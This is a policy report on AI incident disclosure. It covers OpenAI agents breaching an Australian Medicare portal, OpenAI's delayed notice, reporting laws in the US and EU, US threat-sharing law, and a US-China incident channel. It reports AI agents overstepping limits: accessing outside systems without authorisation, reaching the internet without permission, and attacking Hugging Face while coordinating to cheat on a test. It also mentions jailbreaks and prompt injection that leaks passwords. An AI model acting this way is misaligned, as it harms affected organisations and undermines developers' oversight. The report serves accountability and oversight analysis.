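Several outlets, including Tom's Hardware in *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, report that the email came 84 days after the breach. They count from 18 June, the US date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August as the day OpenAI discovered the breach, which may also reflect the time difference. KBIA's date of 18 July for the breach must be wrong, because OpenAI and the tabled documents both put it in June.

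### Why each step took so long

For the first 54 days, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach. OpenAI found it only when it went back through billions of training and test runs, after learning in July that its agents had attacked another company. The government did not find it itself. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the October hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed it.

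OpenAI chose to wait the next 29 days. The company told reporters it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon gave the hearing the same reason and said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information" (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

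A company has some reason to check first, because a false alarm wastes a security team's time and admitting unauthorised access can lead to a lawsuit or a prosecution. But Services Australia held server records that could have helped establish the facts, and it could not repair the flaw until it knew about the breach. The email was also inaccurate despite the extra month. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its post of 28 September lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might not have changed its credentials.

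On 26 August, while Australia waited, OpenAI released a technical account of the July attack. On 16 September it published six reports of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions its models took against their developers' or users' intentions. None of the six appeared to mention Medicare. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI puts cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. It is reasonable to delay publication until a website's security flaw is fixed, but the website's owner should still be told without delay.

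OpenAI then sent the message to a mailbox for vulnerability tips from the public. The mailbox also attracted hoaxes, and staff checked it only once a day. They found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the agency began checking the flaw on Monday, after the weekend. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*.

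OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software, both open-source and commercial. The Medicare email looks like that kind of notice, though nothing published shows that staff were following the policy. A mailbox for tips is a sensible place to report a flaw that nobody has used, but OpenAI's own agent had already used this one to break in. That called for an incident report to the agency's leadership and to ASD as well. Australia could have watched its mailbox better, but OpenAI had other officials it could have told.

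The remaining delay happened inside the Australian government. Services Australia informed ASD five days after receiving the email, and the prime minister's office heard four days after that. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Albanese told the public two days later. The tabled messages show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Two weeks between a first report and a public statement is not unreasonable, but nine days is a long time for a country's own AI safety institute to learn of a breach.

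Nothing published so far shows that OpenAI told the US government or Britain's AISI about the Medicare breach before it told Australia. It had the opportunity, since it was in contact with AISI that August over its models' misbehavior in an AISI test. In a September statement about another incident, OpenAI said it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on how to report misalignment, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI did not name the agencies or say which incidents they had discussed.

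### Why the Hugging Face breach came out sooner

The July attack that led OpenAI to review its records was on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test and coordinated through an improvised message board to cheat on it. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew that its own agents were responsible, and the company contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July.

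METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published outside examinations of the attack on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report and 41 days after Hugging Face went public about it. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In the Medicare case, nobody at OpenAI had found the breach 41 days after it happened.

The attack on Hugging Face was far easier to notice than the one on Services Australia, which partly explains the difference. But Hugging Face also published news of the attack itself. After that, OpenAI could no longer choose whether people would hear about it, and had good reason to let outsiders check its explanation. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI knew for 29 days, so it alone decided when to tell others.

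OpenAI also had earlier warnings. It reported that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled an incident on 5 July did not realise how significant these observations were. The Medicare breach happened about three weeks after the first warnings. If OpenAI had understood them, it might have tightened its controls in time, although the Medicare agent was doing a different kind of task.

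### What the law required

Three laws come closest to covering an incident like this one. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The reporting duty in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines for the companies that signed it, including OpenAI.

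| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests |
| RAISE Act | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Largely follows California's text |
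| AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Article 78 |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | As under Article 55 | Article 78 |

The American definitions are narrow. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident has to fit one of four descriptions:

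- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

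A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Medicare breach hurt nobody and was far below that scale. The agent got past the Australian government's controls, but no published evidence shows that it deceived OpenAI. So OpenAI probably had nothing to report to California.

If SB 53 had covered the breach, its 15-day reporting period would have run from 12 August to 27 August, ending two weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia. But the report would have gone to an emergency office in California, which may pass reports to the governor, the state legislature, other state agencies and the US federal government. The Act does not mention foreign governments, though the US government could have chosen to tell Australia through Five Eyes channels.

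If the New York Act had been in force and had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had until 15 August to report it. That would have been much faster, but the report would have gone to New York rather than Australia.

The European rules fit more closely, because the Code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches. If the rules applied, the five-day limit would have expired on 17 August, 24 days before Australia got its email. OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious, since the agent found mostly unimportant data. Its better argument is that the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never planned to release this one. Companies have told the Commission about some escaped agents anyway, so they may not always rely on that exclusion.

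Even a prompt report to the European Commission might not have reached the Australian government, because Article 78 does not require the Commission to share confidential information with other governments. None of these rules requires the developer to warn the affected country's government directly. California's 24-hour duty comes closest, since the appropriate authority could conceivably be in another country, but it applies only when someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it would not help Australia.

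Ordinary data-breach laws do not fill the gap either. They mostly require the breached organisation to report, and Services Australia could not report a breach it had not noticed.

OpenAI's procedures followed the legal categories. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff investigate an incident and then determine whether the law requires a report or whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". OpenAI therefore decides at its own discretion whether to warn a victim whose case falls outside the reporting laws. The framework also mainly covers models OpenAI has released, and internal ones only in some cases, so it leaves out much of the activity behind the incidents of 2026.

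### What Australia has done since

The Albanese government set up a taskforce to examine whether its processes can handle AI-related cyber incidents. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet leads it, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute and others. ASD is also helping with a separate forensic investigation, and the government sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Services Australia has closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

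At the time of the October hearing, the government was considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome. Anthropic, which had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems by its own models, said that even without such a requirement it would notify Australia "within a matter of days, or sooner". By 1 December the government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027 but had not yet introduced a reporting duty.

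OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. It is reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated graphics chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. These are the company's own figures, but they give some idea of how much recorded activity it had not examined.

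A law that would have helped Australia needs a much lower reporting threshold than the American ones. Unauthorised access to somebody else's computer should be enough to require a report, whether or not it harms anyone. The developer would tell both the affected organisation and its national cyber agency, so that an unmonitored mailbox could not delay the news. The first report could be very short, giving the system, the date and what the developer suspects, and the developer could correct it later. A 72-hour limit starting on 12 August would have brought the news forward by 26 days.

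A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the first 54 days, about two-thirds of the wait. It can even give developers a reason not to search their records, since they have to report only what they find. Australia would therefore also have to require developers to monitor agents that can reach the internet and to review the records promptly. Like the EU, Australia would have little power over a model that the developer keeps off its market.

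## Legal protection for those who report: the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

A company that tells a government about a security failure also creates evidence that customers, shareholders or prosecutors could use against it. Since 2015, the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act has reduced that risk for technical data about cyber threats. The Act is the closest existing model for a law protecting reports about AI, and it already covers some of them. But it does not cover most findings about dangerous capabilities, and a company that reports to CAISI or to a foreign government probably gets no immunity from lawsuits. Congress has also let the Act lapse twice.

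### What the Act protects

The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which describe or identify a threat, and "defensive measures", which detect or stop one. A software flaw or a method of getting past a password check is an indicator, and a filter that blocks an attacker's address is a defensive measure. Companies may share indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the government for cybersecurity purposes, but the Act does not require it.

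| Protection | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from suit | Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing or receipt of the data | Reports to the federal government normally have to go through the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) |
| Antitrust exemption | Competitors may exchange threat data and help each other use it | Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts remain illegal |
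| Freedom-of-information exemption | Federal, state and local bodies may not release the data under open-records laws | It has no end date |
| Trade secrets and legal privilege | A company keeps both when it shares data with the government | The company has to mark commercial information as proprietary |
| Limit on regulators | Governments may not use the data to regulate or penalise a company's lawful activities | They may use it when writing rules about cyber threats |

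A summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), lists most of these protections. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), a lawsuit "shall be promptly dismissed". Prompt dismissal is valuable because even a lawsuit that a company wins can be expensive.

Before sharing threat data, a company has to look for and remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat, either by hand or with software. If a fake email tricked an employee into giving up a password, for example, the company could share the sender's address and the malicious link, but it should normally take out the employee's name. The company also has to protect the threat data it holds from unauthorised access.

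The immunity depends on who receives the report. DHS accepts reports by email, web form and automated feed, but a company that emailed the same data to CAISI, which is in the Commerce Department, would probably lose the immunity and keep the other protections. The Act also excludes foreign governments from the bodies companies may share with, so it gave no protection to OpenAI's email to Services Australia and would give none to a report to AISI.

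American agencies can themselves pass the data on to allies. Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone networks. During that response, information went to 80 other countries. Brown's law firm advises companies that benefit from the Act, but the example shows that a government can share protected data widely once it has it.

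### How much companies have used it

The Act required DHS to build a system for receiving threat data. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs that system, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which sends threat indicators from computer to computer for free. The department's inspector general published figures on the system in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

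| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Two participants account for most of the apparent collapse in sharing in 2022 and its recovery in 2024. The Record reports that a federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million items, stopped in 2022 because of unspecified security concerns about moving data into AIS. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and supplied more than 8 million items. Without it, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million.

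CISA had no strategy for recruiting participants, and many companies saw little reason to join. Security firms wanted better data and a more tangible benefit, according to SC Magazine. An earlier review by several inspectors general, which Mondaq summarises, criticised AIS for sending everyone the same all-inclusive feed. It also found that agencies withheld data because it was classified, sharing it might endanger an operation, or they preferred to share only within their own sector.

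AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. The inspector general approached 135 participants, and only 10 replied. They called AIS useful, but they may well have been the most enthusiastic.

The Act also protects data that companies share directly or through industry groups, so the decline of AIS does not prove that sharing as a whole fell. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews of seven departments and agencies, found that sharing had improved over 2023 and 2024 and that there were no known harms to privacy. The AIS figures suggest, however, that legal protection is not enough to make companies take part. Companies also want useful information in return, so a government that collected AI reports without sending anything back would probably lose contributors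 too.

### A law that keeps expiring

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress restored it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed an extension on 3 February that ran to 30 September and was retroactive to the first expiry date, according to Brown. A third extension followed that autumn (Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026)). As of late November, the Act was due to expire again on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

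The dispute is mostly about online speech, not cyber threats. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, will accept a long renewal only if it bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He is angry at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which influenced content moderation under President Biden. The Act is often called "CISA 2015", and Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing it with the agency.

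The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035, but the Senate had not started debating its own version by early November (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Banks, utilities and other industries want the final bill to keep the extension (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If the final bill drops the extension, the question will probably pass to the new Congress in January. Before the November elections, Roll Call suggested that a Democratic majority in the Senate could negotiate a version of the Act updated for AI. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

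The first lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change". But he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share data. Companies with established habits and contacts can continue through a gap of a few weeks. AI developers would have to build most of their arrangements from scratch, and they are less likely to do so under a law that may expire in a few days.

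Gold Eagle, an AI project run by the Treasury, is a clearinghouse that brings companies and agencies together to find and repair software vulnerabilities quickly. In July, industry associations told House leaders that, according to the administration, the project depends on the Act's protections.

### Three reports about AI

An American developer might want to report a stolen login, a failed safeguard or a dangerous capability found in testing. Information about any of these counts as an indicator only if it describes a "cybersecurity threat", which the Act defines as an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data.

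If an attacker uses an engineer's stolen password to reach the servers holding a model's weights, the developer can share the attacker's addresses, how the attacker got the password and a description of what was copied. The Act easily covers this information because its list of indicators includes the harm an incident caused and the data taken. The definition does not require a human attacker, so a report about an AI agent that broke into another company's servers should also qualify.

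The Act probably covers a report that hidden instructions in an email made an AI agent send out its user's passwords, because the report describes an attack on data. Coverage is less clear if the report says that an ordinary customer found a wording that got a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and a cautious lawyer would not promise immunity. Under the Act, a security control protects a computer system and its information, whereas the chatbot's safeguard protects people outside that system. The developer could argue that the safeguard was keeping information inside the model confidential. But the Act also excludes actions that only break a consumer's terms of service, which may be all the customer did.

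A test result showing that a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon is not a cyber threat indicator, because nobody has attacked a computer. A cyber test may produce both covered and uncovered information. If the model finds an unknown flaw in a router, the Act covers the flaw, but probably not the finding that the model can complete a network attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

The Act therefore gives the least protection to the results that government testers most want to see. Besides the risk of a lawsuit, sharing such a result with other developers carries an antitrust risk, because the result can reveal how good an unreleased product is and when it might be ready.

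### What a law for AI would have to add

The simplest change would be to add safeguard failures, capability results and AI control incidents to the kinds of information the Act names. The House's defence bill does not appear to do this. MeriTalk reports that the bill would add a definition of AI and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. Those changes may help companies that defend networks with AI, but they do not clearly protect a report about what a model can do.

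Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He would renew the Act unchanged for a few years while Congress works on additions, such as coverage of distillation attacks, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and uses them to train another model. This order seems sensible because an argument over new definitions could easily delay a renewal that is already late.

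Congress would also need to decide who can receive protected reports. It could give CAISI the same status as DHS and let the government approve foreign institutes, such as AISI, to receive them. Otherwise, a developer that discovered a danger during a British test might delay warning its testers because, unlike a report to the US government, the warning would not be protected.

AIS would be a poor way to distribute most AI reports. Sending an attacker's address to everyone makes sense because the address becomes less useful to the attacker as more defenders block it. But a working jailbreak becomes more dangerous with each additional recipient until developers fix it, and a biological result may never be safe to circulate widely. A law for AI would have to let the sender restrict onward sharing, much as the Traffic Light Protocol does, and require the government to respect those restrictions.

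If a law like the proposed FRONTIER Act required incident reports, developers would need less encouragement from legal protection to report serious incidents. They would still need it to share near misses, early suspicions and other information with no reporting deadline.

### What developers already tell each other

In March 2025, without waiting for a new law, the main AI developers signed a voluntary agreement as members of the Frontier Model Forum to share information about vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats to their models, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not a participant.

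Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing tests or preparing for incidents. The Forum says it also built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption should help when members exchange details of an attack on their servers, but it would not obviously cover a biological test result. That may be one reason the agreement's scope is narrow, although the Forum's stated reason is to keep the information useful.

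In the first year, members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It reports "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no figures for how many reports members sent, how quickly they sent them or what changed as a result. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that the full agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone enforces it.

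Governments receive no information under the agreement as the Forum describes it. In May 2026 the Forum was still planning to "explore" sharing with governments and to bring in other developers. A member may tell a government about its own findings, and some do, but the six companies could share a jailbreak that works on all their models without AISI or CAISI learning of it.

The Forum warns that developers will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. This is probably true, and a good reason not to treat every exchange between engineers as a formal incident report. But it would not justify exempting a serious incident from compulsory reporting just because the developer had already mentioned it to its competitors.

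### Outside testers and employees

The 2015 Act protects organisations that share data. It was not written for researchers who break a model's safeguards or employees who report their employer, and both can lose a lot by coming forward.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people who test computer security in good faith. This policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing the researcher's account, and it concerns security flaws, which may not include a chatbot's tendency to give harmful advice. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters more from day to day, because a company can close an account in minutes without going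 to court.

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have promised not to retaliate against some outside evaluators who test in good faith. A law could extend similar protection to anyone who follows published rules, but that protection should not cover harm to third parties. When AISI's agents attacked outsiders in July 2026, a promise from Anthropic or OpenAI not to sue could not have settled what AISI owed the people affected.

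Employees often know about a problem before any tester does. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees who report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on more general laws.

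SB 53 also lists who may receive a protected report: the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the power to act. The list omits outside evaluators and foreign institutes. If OpenAI did dismiss employees in 2026 over their contact with outside evaluators, which the company disputes, it is unclear whether SB 53 would have protected them. Adding embedded evaluators to the list would make sense as companies begin to host them.

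The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect contractors as well as employees when they report security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a serious danger. The company need not have broken any law, which is important because much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

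### Can protection hide negligence?

Immunity and secrecy can also protect a negligent company. Suppose a developer leaves a server holding its model weights open to the internet for months, and someone copies them. The developer reports the theft to DHS and marks the report as proprietary. Journalists cannot get the report through a freedom-of-information request, and regulators may be unable to use it against the company. The company's customers may never learn of the theft.

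A law can reduce this problem by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. The 2015 Act partly does this. Its immunity covers the sharing of data, so anyone harmed by the open server could still sue over the poor security. They would have to prove their case from the company's own records and other evidence. The restriction on regulators is more troubling. It protects only "lawful activities", but lawyers could dispute whether careless security was lawful. An AI law could state plainly that a regulator may investigate the same facts independently and punish any violations it finds. Congress could also deny immunity to a company that is grossly negligent in how it shares data. A Senate committee's version of the 2015 Act included that exception, but the final text does not.

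American aviation has used a similar compromise since the 1970s. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before anyone else uses the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator can still record it but will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI law could likewise treat near misses leniently and leave harm to the ordinary law. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot risks a career, while an AI company may weigh a fine against its profits.

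The 2015 Act's exemption from freedom-of-information requests has no end date. Time limits would deal with the secrecy. A report about a software flaw could become public once a repair is available, or after 90 days, a period many security researchers already use. Jailbreaks that still work and details of biological weapons would need to stay secret longer, but the company or agency should have to renew the restriction and give a reason each time.

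A government could also publish annual totals showing how many reports of each kind it received, how long companies took to send them, and how many of the problems remained unrepaired. Such totals can be useful. The inspector general's figures on AIS showed that the system depended on a single contributor, without naming it. Anonymity is harder to preserve in AI because there are few leading developers. If the government announced that one company had lost its weights, journalists could probably find out which one quickly. The government might have to group rare events or publish them a year late, and accept that some companies will be identified anyway.

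## The United States and China: an incident channel between rivals

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but by mid-November it was not yet working. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Chinese officials would need a way to find out whether it was an accident or an attack. Allies can share such information through their intelligence channels, but the United States and China have to build a channel while each tries to beat the other at AI.

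### What the two governments have put in writing

The United States and China held their previous official AI talks in May 2024, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In May 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, just after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal left out American export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

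Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. Both establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November" and China "in November". Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. China did not define one either. The two militaries also planned a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

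Shortly before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, VOA (2026) cited a Reuters report that the notification mechanism was not yet operational. Until then, the two sides had relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the channel. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견..."건설적 전략 안정 관계 구축하자* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to write an action plan for their overall relationship. The US had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg described the summit in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

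Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. Neither government has explained how the commitment would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding that humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

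| Subject | Who stated it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Both governments, 25–26 September | Written by both |
| Keeping AI under human control | Xi, 19 November | China's written account |
| Exchanging good practice in testing models before release | Bessent, 10 November | Prepared speech, as something he expected |
| A human involved in every major military operation | Bessent, 20 November | Television interview |
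| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump, 20 November | Remarks to reporters, without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) |

Only the September agreement commits both governments in writing. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but it is unclear whether that meeting counted as the November exchange. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open.

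### What older hotlines can teach

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a better model for the channel than the Cold War "red telephone", to which some people have compared it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create the centers on 15 September 1987 and opened them in Washington and Moscow the following year. Their staff sent each other standard notices, such as advance warnings of ballistic missile launches, and later the data and inspection notices that arms treaties required.

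The 1963 hotline between American and Soviet leaders remained the main link for emergencies. A 1971 agreement required each side to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and lead to war. Either side could also ask about an incident it couldn't explain. An AI channel needs to give both countries a similar right to ask, because the victim of an attack will often notice it before the country it came from does.

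In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the same centres for questions about cyber incidents, which resemble AI incidents much more than missile launches do. Such a channel can clear up an honest misunderstanding, but it does little when one side is lying. The Obama administration used the link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the warning but continued to deny that it was interfering.

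A working channel first needs a named office on each side, staffed day and night. Bessent and He can negotiate the channel, but they should not have to answer calls themselves at all hours. An office also makes it a little harder for a government to avoid a call. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

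The office must also pass messages on. In January 1995, Russian radar operators briefly thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the operators. An AI office would need standing instructions to alert both the national cyber agency and the military.

Next, the two sides have to agree on what to report. The Wire China cited US media reports that the May summit would cover unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) notes that China's account of the September talks also mentions working together to prevent misuse. Unexpected behaviour and misuse could both become categories of incident. Theft of model weights would be a poor choice, since American officials would often suspect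 China.

Broad terms will cause confusion in translation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official media translated Xi's November remark as "safety risks" in English and "security risks" in Korean. The two governments also use different names for the technology. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American term "super intelligence" but kept writing "AI", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. It would be safer to define an incident by what happened, for example that an AI agent entered a computer in the other country without permission.

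A first message should be short enough to send before anyone understands the whole incident:

- what happened, when, and to which systems
- whether it is still going on, and how to stop it
- the technical details the other side needs to recognise it
- what the sender thinks caused it, and how sure it is
- when the next update will come

The United States and China have already agreed to report nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Both belong to a 1986 convention, written after Chernobyl, that requires a country to report the time, place and nature of such an accident and to follow up with more information. An AI agreement could require the receiving office to acknowledge a message within an hour and, within a day, to report what it knows or say that it knows nothing yet.

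Both offices also need to verify who sent each message. The 1963 hotline used teleprinters, and each government gave the other, through its embassy, the coding tapes needed to read its messages. Today officials could hand over digital keys in person and test them every day. Written, signed messages are safer than phone calls because AI can now imitate voices.

Finally, the two governments should agree that a warning is not an admission of guilt. International civil aviation has a similar rule, under which accident investigators try to prevent further accidents, not assign blame. Either government could still accuse the other of an attack, but it would need evidence other than the warning. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar,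 OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

### Neither government knows enough about its own companies

Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin argue in Delo, a Slovenian newspaper, that leading companies in both countries do not give their governments the information an incident channel would need. No US federal law requires them to report it, and the White House accord of September sets no reporting deadline. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways to report breaches and other incidents, but it is not a regulator.

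The July attack on Hugging Face shows how an incident channel could go wrong, because OpenAI took 12 days to discover that its agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company and Beijing had asked about the attack after five days, American officials could have checked with OpenAI and honestly replied that they knew of no American involvement. That answer would have looked like a lie a week later, when OpenAI discovered its agents' role. The government therefore has to say in its reply which companies it has asked and what they have checked, and correct the reply as soon as it learns more.

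China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides responsibility for AI among several agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, also oversee parts of the field. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that all four took part only as supporting agencies in an earlier AI dialogue with the US. The National Security Council and State Department led the US side.

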